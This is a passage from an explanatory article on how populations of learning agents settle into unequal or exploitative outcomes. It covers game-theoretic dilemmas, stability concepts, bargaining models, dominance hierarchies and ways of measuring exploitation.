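# Exploitative but stable outcomes in populations of reinforcement learning agents

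## Learning agents in games where self-interest and the common good conflict

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once in a shared environment, with each adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward. Behaviour that raises one agent's reward often lowers the others'. A population can then settle into a pattern in which some agents take from others, live off their work or keep them away from a resource. Such a pattern is exploitative when one agent gains from another's cooperation or weakness and the other gets less than a stated fair baseline, such as what each would get if both cooperated. It is stable, in the loosest sense, when it persists as the agents keep learning, though there are several stricter definitions.

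Researchers at DeepMind supplied most of the vocabulary and the test games in 2017 and 2018. The games look like simple video games about picking apples. They draw on an older economic literature on fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where whoever takes a unit of the resource keeps the whole gain while everyone shares the depletion.

### Agents, rewards and Markov games

An agent in this field is a program that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. The sum of its rewards over one run of the game (an episode) is its return. What the agent learns to increase is usually a discounted return, in which a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead counts for only a fraction of its face value:

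$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent *i* at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, an apple collected a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% as much as one collected now.

The agents in the two 2017 papers learn by trial and error, using Q-learning. A small neural network estimates the return that would follow each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random, which lets it discover new behaviour. Training then moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

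A Markov game puts N learning agents in one environment. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all agents' actions. An observation function determines how much each agent sees. In their game, each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it may help ruin an orchard whose far end it cannot see.

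The agents also learn independently. Each treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about what they are learning. Because the other agents keep changing, each agent's environment keeps changing too, and the assumptions behind single-agent Q-learning no longer hold. This is deliberate in both 2017 papers, which study what happens when ordinary learners interact and do not try to design a better learner.

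### Greed and fear in two-player games

The conflict itself is easier to see in a game with one move. Two agents each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

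1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

Greed and fear here refer to differences between payoffs. Greed means that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when the other agent cooperates, and fear means that it does when the other agent defects. Three classic games differ in whether they have greed, fear, or both. Each cell in the tables gives the row agent's payoff first.

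**Prisoner's Dilemma** (greed and fear)

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag Hunt** (fear only)

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Chicken** (greed only)

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is equally bad for both agents. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Chicken also has two, but in each of them one agent defects and gets 4 while the other cooperates and gets 1. The cooperator would get 3 if both cooperated, but it cannot improve its payoff alone, because defecting too would leave it with 0.

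All three tables are symmetric, so swapping the agents changes nothing. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods for encouraging cooperation among learning agents assume this symmetry. They restate the four conditions separately for each agent, so a dilemma can be harsher for one than for the other.

### From single moves to policies

Leibo and colleagues objected that matrix games treat cooperation as a single act, when in practice it stretches over time, comes in degrees, and depends on partial information about what the other side has started to do. They instead applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. In their method, one set of policies in a Markov game counts as cooperating and a separate set counts as defecting. Policies from the two sets play each other, and their average returns give estimates of R, P, S and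 T. If these estimates satisfy the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma, in which selfish policies benefit the individual but leave the group worse off than cooperation would.

Deciding which policies count as cooperative is difficult because cooperativeness is a matter of degree. The experimenter has to choose a measurable behaviour and set a threshold for it.

In Gathering, the first of the two games, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The shooter gets no direct reward but can pick apples alone until the rival returns. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where a removed rival stayed away for long. They fired less where apples were plentiful. When apples grew back faster than one agent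 could pick them, even the most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack.

Policies from the scarce settings then served as defectors and policies from the abundant settings as cooperators. Most of the resulting dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear motivate defection. Greed arises because a removed rival eats nothing. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

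In Wolfpack, the second game, two wolves chase a prey. Every wolf near the capture gets a reward, and a joint capture can bring a larger reward than a solitary one. Larger bonuses for joint captures, and a larger radius within which a wolf counts as present, led the wolves to hunt together more. The estimated payoffs included examples of all three classic games.

Even where Gathering and Wolfpack both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned differently in them. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills involved. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, and in each game the larger network helped with the harder skill. Whether a population ends up exploitative may therefore depend on which behaviour is easier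 to learn as well as on the payoffs.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

With more than two agents, a payoff table becomes unwieldy and is usually replaced by a diagram due to the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* agents cooperate. One line shows an agent's payoff if it cooperates, and a second line shows its payoff if it defects. At any point, the higher line shows which choice gives the agent the larger payoff.

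In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns 0 if the other agent defects and 3 if it cooperates, while a defector earns 1 and 4, so the defection line lies above the cooperation line throughout. In the Stag Hunt, a cooperator earns 0 and 4, and a defector earns 1 and 3. The lines cross, and defection is ahead only on the left, where few others cooperate. This incentive to defect is called fear. In Chicken, the lines cross the other way, and defection is ahead only on the right, where there are cooperators to exploit. This incentive is called greed.

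Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, carried the definition over to N agents in these terms. Write $c(\ell)$ and $d(\ell)$ for the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector when ℓ of the other agents cooperate. (Their own notation sometimes counts the agent itself and sometimes does not.) A game is then a sequential social dilemma when

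- $c(N-1) > d(0)$: everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting;
- $c(N-1) > c(0)$: cooperating with everyone beats cooperating alone;
- $d(\ell) > c(\ell)$ for small ℓ (fear), for large ℓ (greed), or for both.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the later research uses two grid games in which an apple is worth a reward of 1. One is a commons dilemma, where each agent has an incentive to take too much of a shared resource. The other is a public goods dilemma, where each agent has an incentive to let others do the work of providing a shared benefit.

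Harvest is a commons dilemma. An apple grows back only if other apples are left within two squares of it, and the more there are, the faster it grows back. A bare patch stays bare until the episode ends, usually after 1,000 steps. Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on a small map learns to harvest with restraint, since it can collect later what it leaves now. When other agents are present, they may take the apples it leaves.

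The exact regrowth rates differ between versions of the game. The table gives the chance per step that an empty spot regrows its apple. The last column comes from *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large suite of test games.

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Agapiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
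| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A patch with only two apples left is much more likely to run out in the newest version of the game than in the oldest, so raw returns from different papers are hard to compare.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away. In Hughes and colleagues' version, growth stops when waste covers 40% of the river, and each episode starts just past that point. An agent has to leave the orchard and clean the river before any agent can eat. Cleaning earns no reward by itself, and the apples it produces go to whoever is in the orchard.

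Agents in both games can also fire a beam at one another, but its effect depends on the version. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, the beam removes its target for 25 steps and does not directly change either agent's reward. Removal leaves fewer agents competing for apples, so agents can use it to drive rivals off a territory. In both of Hughes and colleagues' games, the beam is a fine that takes 50 reward from the target and 1 from the shooter, and both stay on the map. Each fine destroys the equivalent of 51 apples without driving anyone away, though it can teach the target to behave differently.

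Both versions are still in use. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) uses removal, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the fine. In the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the beam both removes and fines agents.

To test whether Harvest and Cleanup are social dilemmas, researchers have to construct cooperating and defecting policies, because nobody can derive them on paper. Hughes and colleagues barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup, then plotted the diagrams. Both games met the conditions for a dilemma. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead trained cooperators on the whole team's reward and defectors on their own. They found that the incentive to defect in Cleanup was greed. At least three agents had to clean before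 apples grew, and beyond that point a free-rider did better than a cleaner. In Harvest, the incentive was fear. An agent did best to cooperate if all the others did, but a single defector on an open map badly hurt everyone else by taking the last apples of each patch.

That result for Harvest does not fit well with the standard economic prediction, as summarized by Perolat and colleagues, that taking more typically brings a higher return whatever the others do. The choice of policies probably accounts for some of the difference, because a Schelling diagram compares two chosen kinds of behaviour in a game, and a different pair can give a different dilemma. Perolat and colleagues' own diagram of Harvest compared using the removal beam with not using it. Late in training, using the beam brought an agent a higher return however many others used it, so every agent fired at equilibrium. The average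 return would have been highest with seven agents not firing.

### The games as they are used now

Melting Pot and SocialJax are the current test suites. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot to test whether trained agents cope with partners they have never met. Version 2.0 has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. SocialJax has nine games, including Cleanup and three forms of Harvest, and trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot on the same hardware.

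*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added hidden rules to both games and had eight large language models play them. The models had no training in the games and learned by keeping notes from one trial to the next. Every team of five stripped its orchard before the trial ended. In the cleaning game, with nearly every model, fewer agents did the work as the trials went on. When five different models shared a river, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Measured against the all-Claude team, this is exploitation, and Claude had written in its notes that another agent never cleaned.

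### Four measures of a population

An agent's return is a poor measure of how well its group is doing. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed four measures, and most later work has kept them in some form. Let $G_i$ be the return of agent $i$, $N$ the number of agents and $T$ the number of steps in an episode.

Efficiency is the reward that the whole population collects per step:

$$\text{Efficiency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} G_i}{T}\right]$$

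Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that adds up the gaps between every pair of agents and scales them by the total:

$$\text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert G_i - G_j\rvert}{2N\sum_{i} G_i}$$

The equality measure is 1 when all N agents receive the same amount. When one agent receives everything, the measure falls to 1/N, which is close to 0 in a large group.

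Sustainability is the average time at which rewards arrive, taken first for each agent and then across agents:

$$\text{Sustainability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t_i\right], \qquad t_i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r_{i,t} > 0\right]$$

A low value means that the apples came early and then ran out.

Peace counts the agent-steps that agents did not spend removed from the game, divided by the length of the episode. With $I_{i,t}$ equal to 1 when agent *i* is sitting out a removal at step *t* and 0 otherwise,

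$$\text{Peace} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\right]}{T}$$

This is the average number of agents in play at any moment. Demir and colleagues describe peace more broadly, as the degree to which policies show defection, but the formula depends only on removals. If the beam only fines agents, as in the games of Hughes and colleagues, no agent is removed and peace would stay at N however often they fired.

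Suppose two agents play for 1,000 steps. One collects 300 apples, and the other collects 100 and is removed from play for 250 steps. Efficiency is 0.4, equality is 0.75 and peace is 1.75 out of 2. Sustainability depends on when the agents collect the apples. It is about 500 if they collect them evenly through the episode and about 100 if they collect them all in the first 200 steps.

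## What makes an unequal outcome stable

None of these four measures records whether a pattern lasts. Game theorists, biologists and machine-learning researchers all speak of stable outcomes, but they mean at least five different things by the word:

- Nash equilibrium, as defined above: no agent gains by changing alone.
- Evolutionary stability: if nearly everyone in a population follows one strategy and a few mutants try another, the mutants do worse and disappear.
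- A fixed point of the learning dynamics: the learning rule, applied to the population's current behaviour, leaves that behaviour as it is. The fixed point is itself unstable if a small push away from it grows.
- Persistence of the same winners: the agents that are ahead early in training are still ahead much later.
- Recovery: after a shock, such as the loss of some agents or of part of the resource, the population returns to its earlier pattern or performance. Resilience scores measure this.

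Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games*, classes evolutionary stability as static because it depends only on the players' incentives to change strategy, not on how they react to them. Nash equilibrium is static in the same sense. The other three properties depend on how the agents learn.

An outcome can be a Nash equilibrium without being evolutionarily stable. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study a game in which an offerer and an accepter divide one unit of something. The offerer gives either half or a small share, say 5%. At the same moment the accepter demands either half or the small share. A low offer that meets a high demand leaves both with nothing, and in every other case the offer goes through. Suppose all offerers give half and all accepters demand half. Nobody gains by changing alone,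 so this is a Nash equilibrium. But an accepter that would settle for 5% also receives half, since all the offers are generous, and so nothing drives such accepters out. If they drift above about 53% of the population, low offers earn more than fair ones and the fair outcome collapses. The unfair outcome, with low offers and low demands, is evolutionarily stable. (There is no case the other way round, because every evolutionarily stable outcome is also a Nash equilibrium.)

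A fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose agents learn by copying whoever earns more, and all of them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nothing changes, because there are no defectors to copy. But any one agent would earn more by defecting, so if one tries it, the others will copy it and cooperation will end.

A pattern that isn't a fixed point can also last to the end of a training run if learning is slow. A pattern can also last while the agents change places within it. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary runs with fast learning in which agents settled into a rank, held it for some generations and then moved to a different one.

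Recovery is also separate from whether the same agents stay ahead. After a disturbance, two agents in an unequal equilibrium of Chicken may settle into reversed roles, which restores the total payoff but changes who gets the larger share. In Harvest, the same agents may stay ahead for a whole episode even though a stripped patch never grows back.

### Why equilibrium does not imply equality

Chicken has two unequal equilibria, which give 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, and an equal one with a lower total payoff. If an agent's opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so if both agents cooperate with probability one half, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each then earns 2 on average. Their total is 4, compared with 5 in the unequal equilibria and 6 under mutual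 cooperation, because a quarter of the time both defect and get nothing.

Whether a population stays at this equal mixture depends on whether its members can tell one another apart. In a single population of indistinguishable agents, if defectors come to outnumber cooperators, cooperating earns more reward than defecting, and the population returns to the equal mixture.

The agents can also be split into two groups, A and B, with each agent playing only against members of the other group. Cooperating half the time is then still a Nash equilibrium and a fixed point, but any small difference between the groups grows. If A cooperates slightly less than half the time, B's members do better by cooperating more. That makes defecting more profitable for A's members, who then cooperate even less. This continues until A always defects and B always cooperates.

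O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, maps this process for a closely related game. The two unequal outcomes are stable, and an unstable rest point lies between them. When both groups learn at the same speed, the two outcomes have equal basins of attraction. (The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a population ends up there.)

### The folk theorem

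Repeating a game adds many more equilibria, and most of them are unequal. The main result here is the folk theorem, which relies on the idea of a minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Under the folk theorem, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than its minmax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium, provided that the game repeats without end and the players are patient enough, meaning that their discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

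In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. Two players, Row and Column, could follow a repeating five-round plan. For the first three rounds Row defects while Column cooperates, and for the next two both cooperate. If either player ever departs from the plan, both defect forever.

Over a cycle Row collects 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 18, or 3.6 per round, while Column collects 6, or 1.2 per round. To see whether Column would rather break the plan, look at its worst moment, the start of the three bad rounds. With γ = 0.99, its discounted average payoff from there on is

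$$V = \frac{3\gamma^3 + 3\gamma^4}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4} \approx 1.18$$

If Column defects instead, it gets 1 in that round and in every later round, which is worse than keeping to the plan. In a good round, defecting gets it 4 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 1.03, compared with at least 1.20 for keeping to the plan. Row gets three times as much as Column and has even less reason to deviate, so the plan is an equilibrium. Column gets 1.2 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so it is exploited relative to that baseline.

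With more patient players, Column's average payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1, and Row's can approach 3.67. Row may not need Column to agree to a plan, since extortionate strategies let one player impose an unequal split on an opponent that adapts. But the theorem also covers the equal payoffs (3, 3). It shows that all these equilibria exist, but it gives no reason to expect one over another and doesn't show that learning agents will find any of them. An agent has to remember earlier rounds to carry out the threat, so a policy that responds only to the current screen cannot do it.

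### A demand game with arbitrary tags

A class-like division can also arise without threats or differences in ability. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) have pairs of agents divide a pie. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70%. If the two demands total 100% or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

| | 30 | 50 | 70 |
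|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose one group always asks for 70. A member of the other group gets nothing if it asks for 50 or 70, so its best demand is 30. The best demand against a group that always asks for 30 is 70. Each side is therefore doing as well as it can given what the other does, which makes the 70-30 split an equilibrium. The equal split, 50 against 50, is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both splits use the whole pie, so no alternative would raise the total, whereas in Chicken there is an alternative to the exploitative outcome that would. The group that gets 30 can object only that it gets less than the equal share of 50.

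The agents in this model remember the last *m* demands that opponents made to them and use them to predict the next demand. They usually choose the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability they choose at random. Let *h* be the share of remembered demands that were for 70, and *l* the share that were for 30. Asking for 30 always earns 30, asking for 50 earns 50(1 − *h*) on average, and asking for 70 earns 70*l* on average. An agent therefore asks for 30 when more than 40% of the demands it remembers were for 70 and fewer than about 43% were for 30.

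In a population without visible differences, the agents either all come to ask for half or enter what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which some ask for 70, others ask for 30, and many pies go to waste. In one run with 100 agents, this state lasted more than a billion periods, and the average share was about a quarter of the pie. No agent won permanently, because agents kept switching between high and low demands.

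The researchers then gave each agent a dark or light tag, which others could see but which had no other effect on the game. Agents now kept separate memories of dark and light opponents. If dark agents happened to make several high demands of light ones early on, light agents remembered this and began to ask for less, which led dark agents to ask for more. In one run with 50 agents of each colour, after 225 periods agents split equally with others of their own colour, but dark agents took 70 when they played light ones. Another run had the same result except that light agents fought among themselves. This second pattern is not an equilibrium of the game, but it can persist for a long time.

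O'Connor's (2025) lecture slides describe tags as a symmetry breaker. Agents without tags can't follow a rule such as "one of us takes 70 and the other 30", because neither knows which share is its own. Tags allow a rule like "dark gets more", which settles who takes the larger share in every pair.

When errors are rare, theory predicts that a society will spend most of its time at the equal split in the very long run, because the equal split takes more errors to undo than the alternatives do. But an unequal convention can take extremely long to give way. For 10 untagged agents with a memory of 13 demands, leaving the fractious state took more than 100,000 periods on average, and the time grew exponentially with memory and with population size. The class-like pattern lasted longer still, and Axtell and colleagues saw too few escapes to estimate its duration, even in small populations with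 short memories. They note that a million interactions per agent is out of reach for a human society. Software agents can play that many rounds, so the long-run prediction may matter more for them.

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, re-examined the model with agents that learn by reinforcement. Each agent keeps a preference $J_j$ for each demand *j* and updates it after every round:

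$$J_j \leftarrow (1-\varphi)\,J_j + \pi_j, \qquad P_j = \frac{e^{\beta J_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta J_k}}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the payoff the agent just earned from demand *j* (zero for demands it did not make), φ is the rate at which old payoffs fade, and $P_j$ is the probability of making demand *j* next time. A large β means the agent nearly always makes the demand it prefers.

The discriminatory convention was more stable than in the original model, where it was only a slow transition. Here it was an attractor, a state that the dynamics approach and then stay in. Populations reached it only when they started out biased toward it, never from neutral random starts. Weisbuch concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination that began in some other way, such as through war or invasion, but does not create classes out of an equal society. The fractious state did not appear, and Weisbuch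 suspects that the constant rate of random choices in the original model had produced it.

### Why the smaller group tends to get less

When two groups are the same size, chance decides which one ends up with the larger share. Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* shows that a difference in size makes one group more likely to get it. In the simulations, agents divide 10 units by asking for 4, 5 or 6, and strategies that earn more than average spread within each group. Members of the two groups have the same preferences and abilities, and none are prejudiced. With groups of equal size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in the equal split, and the rest divided evenly between the two unequal outcomes. When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% ended with the minority asking for 4 and the majority for 6, and fewer than 7% ended with the reverse.

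A small group can end up with the smaller share because it learns faster. Its members mostly meet outsiders, so they adapt quickly to how outsiders behave, while members of the large group seldom meet the minority and adapt to it slowly. At first, when demands are still mixed, a low demand is often the safest reply, so the minority learns to make low demands. The majority then gradually learns that high demands succeed. O'Connor compares the majority to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer adapt, so the other has to swerve.

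If this explanation is right, the effect should reverse when the low demand is small enough. Let the low demand be *L* out of 10 and the high demand 10 − *L*, and suppose that opponents at first make the low, middle and high demands equally often. A low demand always earns *L*. A high demand succeeds a third of the time, so it earns (10 − *L*)/3 on average. The low demand therefore earns more than the high demand only when *L* is above 2.5. O'Connor, who simulated agents that reply to remembered demands, found a minority disadvantage when *L* was 3, 4 or 4.5, and a minority advantage when it was 1 or 2. The advantage was much weaker than the disadvantage because most populations settled on the equal split when the demands were so extreme.

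Several realistic additions made things worse for the minority. Risk-averse agents prefer small certain amounts, and this preference turned the minority's advantage at *L* = 2 into a disadvantage. Suspicion of strangers also hurt the minority. With *L* = 3 and a majority of 90%, the majority got the larger share in about 20% of runs, but this rose to about 85% when agents always opened with a high demand against an unfamiliar group. The effect depends on how agents learn, however. Bruner found no effect when the same fraction of each group switches to its best reply in every period, because both groups then adapt equally fast.

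It is less clear how much real inequality these models explain. *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* (2019) raises the case of African slavery on land taken from indigenous people. We can easily match slaveholders to the high demand and the enslaved to the low one, but the demand game has no move for violence. Slaveholders used violence to keep people enslaved, whereas in the model the disadvantaged group keeps making low demands because that is its best response to everyone else's behaviour.

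### Dominance hierarchies among reinforcement learners

Rachum and colleagues tested whether standard reinforcement learners develop lasting unequal roles by themselves. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents on a version of Chicken. In each episode, the agents form random pairs and each agent makes one move, either hawk (the aggressive move) or dove. It sees only a number that identifies its opponent. Two doves get 0 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two hawks get −10 each. Every agent has its own neural network, and the reward has no term for rank.

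Within each population, nearly every pair settled into fixed roles, with one agent playing hawk and the other dove. Together these roles formed a pecking order. The 300 populations produced 248 different pecking orders out of 32,768 possible, so an agent's rank was close to arbitrary. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

In a strict order, the top agent earns 5 per round on average and the others earn 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2, for an overall average of 1.5. A pair that took turns at being the hawk would also earn 1.5 each, and only the three highest ranks earn more than that. But these agents have no memory and no clock, so they cannot take turns. The equal arrangement available to them is to randomize, playing dove with probability 8/13, which earns everyone about −0.77. Only the lowest-ranked agent earns less than that in the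 strict order. This result depends on the payoffs chosen, under which a hawk and a dove together earn more than two doves. In the Chicken game in the previous tables, two cooperators earn the most together.

The hierarchy depends on agents' ability to recognize each other. As the experimenters replaced the opponent's number with a random one more often, dominance relationships weakened. This fits the argument that the equal mixture is stable when agents can't tell each other apart.

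The experimenters also moved some trained agents into new groups with untrained ones, and then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced in a median of 80% of cases, compared with about half by chance. Enforcement partly explains this. A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent usually meets another hawk and gets −10 instead of −2, so it learns to yield. The dominant agent also gets −10, but it keeps playing hawk because it has learned to. The pattern thus recovered after most of the population was replaced, though in other runs with faster learning the same agents did not keep their ranks.

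Unlike Weisbuch's agents, these agents reached unequal roles without a biased start, probably because the games differ. In the demand game, populations that start out neutral move toward an equal equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, but Chicken has no such equilibrium.

### What favours the equal split

Where an equal equilibrium of this kind exists, it is often the most likely outcome. In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, populations are more likely to evolve the fair demand than the unequal ones, which *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes as a central finding. Some theorists, including Ken Binmore, think this partly explains why humans care about fairness. One reason for the finding is the waste in mixed populations, where agents that ask for 7 fail when they meet each other, while agents that ask for 5 always succeed with one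 another.

The finding depends on the model, however. Cochran and O'Connor's *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Norms* examines whether rewards are proportional to what each side contributes. In its simple models of cultural evolution, inequity is much more likely to emerge than equity.

Repeated play can also dislodge an established unfair norm. In Mandal and colleagues' one-shot game, low offers and low demands are evolutionarily stable. In the repeated version, the same offerer and accepter meet again with probability γ after each round, so a match lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average. Some players always play high, some always play low, and others, called compliers, start high and then copy the other side's last move.

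Suppose offerers and accepters are all compliers, and a few offerers appear that always offer little. A complying offerer keeps half of the unit in every round. The stingy offerer gets nothing in the first round, because the accepter demands half. From the second round on, the accepter copies the low offer and settles for 5%, so the stingy offerer keeps 95%. Its average payoff is 0.95γ. The fair population resists as long as

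$$0.5 > 0.95\,\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < 0.526$$

which corresponds to matches of about two rounds. In longer matches, complying accepters teach offerers that stinginess pays. An accepter that always demands half does not have this weakness, because the stingy offerer never earns anything from it. Complying offerers paired with such firm accepters resist the stingy strategy however long the match is. This differs from the usual result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where reciprocal cooperation typically needs long matches.

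A population in which everyone always plays low is evolutionarily stable against each of the fair pairs, so a few fair mutants cannot overturn it in a very large population, but in small populations chance can help them. Mandal and colleagues started populations of up to 100 offerers and 100 accepters in the fully unfair state, let rare mutants appear, and followed them for 100,000 generations. Fair play emerged, mostly through complying offerers. When payoffs strongly affected reproduction, fair play was more common in short matches than in long ones. It also became less common as the populations grew, because chance fluctuations that let a fair minority take over are rarer in larger populations.

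## Exploitation between learning agents

The learning agents described so far ignore how the others learn. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can get the partner to learn to accept a poor payoff. Researchers call this exploitation, but they compare the partner's payoff with different baselines, so an outcome can count as exploitation under one baseline but not another.

### Baselines for exploitation

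An exploited agent may earn less than it would under mutual cooperation, less than it could secure alone, or less than it contributed. A two-player game of Cleanup with made-up returns shows how far these benchmarks can differ. If the agents took turns at the river, each would earn 100. Instead, one agent does all the cleaning and earns 30, while the other stays in the orchard and earns 150. If neither cleaned, both would earn nothing. An agent with the whole map to itself would earn 80.

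| Baseline | Cleaner's return under it | Does 30 fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 100 | Yes |
| The most it can get while the other free-rides | 30 | No |
| Playing with no other agent present | 80 | Yes |
| Its contribution (Shapley value) | 130 | Yes |

"What it could secure alone" can mean either the most the cleaner can earn while the other agent free-rides or what it would earn if the other agent were absent. The first is 30, because the cleaner would get nothing if it stopped cleaning. The second is 80, because the free-rider would not be there to eat the apples.

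Contribution is harder to measure. Without the cleaner the total would fall by 180, and without the free-rider it would fall by 100. These amounts add up to 280, but the total is only 180. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory, resolves this overlap by averaging what each agent adds over the possible orders in which they could join. The cleaner adds 80 if it joins first and 180 if it joins second, so its share is 130. The free-rider adds 0 if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, so its share is 50.

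Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats an agent as exploited if it earns less than it would have by learning independently. The thesis studies agents that can pay one another out of their own rewards. In one of its games, an agent has to pull a lever, losing 1, before another agent can collect 10 at a door. An agent that stays where it is loses nothing. If the agent at the door pays the other 2, they end up with 8 and 1, which is unequal, but the agent at the lever still does better than by staying put. Once that agent has learned to pull the lever, however, the payer can raise its own return by paying less. If the payments stop and the other agent keeps pulling, it is exploited, because it gets −1 instead of 0. Letting agents reject payments prevented exploitation, but cooperation usually failed as well.

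Exploitation requires one agent to gain from what another does, so unequal or low payoffs alone don't establish it. Two agents in Harvest may pick from separate patches, one richer than the other, without either gaining from the other's actions. Under mutual defection, both agents get less than they would from mutual cooperation, but neither gains from the other's cooperation.

"Exploitable" also has a technical sense, from games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a policy is exploitable if an opponent who knew the policy could do better against it than equilibrium play allows. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock is exploitable, but choosing among the three with equal probability is not. A policy can be exploitable even if no opponent exploits it. Researchers use the term more loosely for social dilemmas. In that sense, agents that always cooperate are exploitable,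 as are agents with a built-in aversion to having more than others, but none of these agents is exploited when they interact only with each other.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

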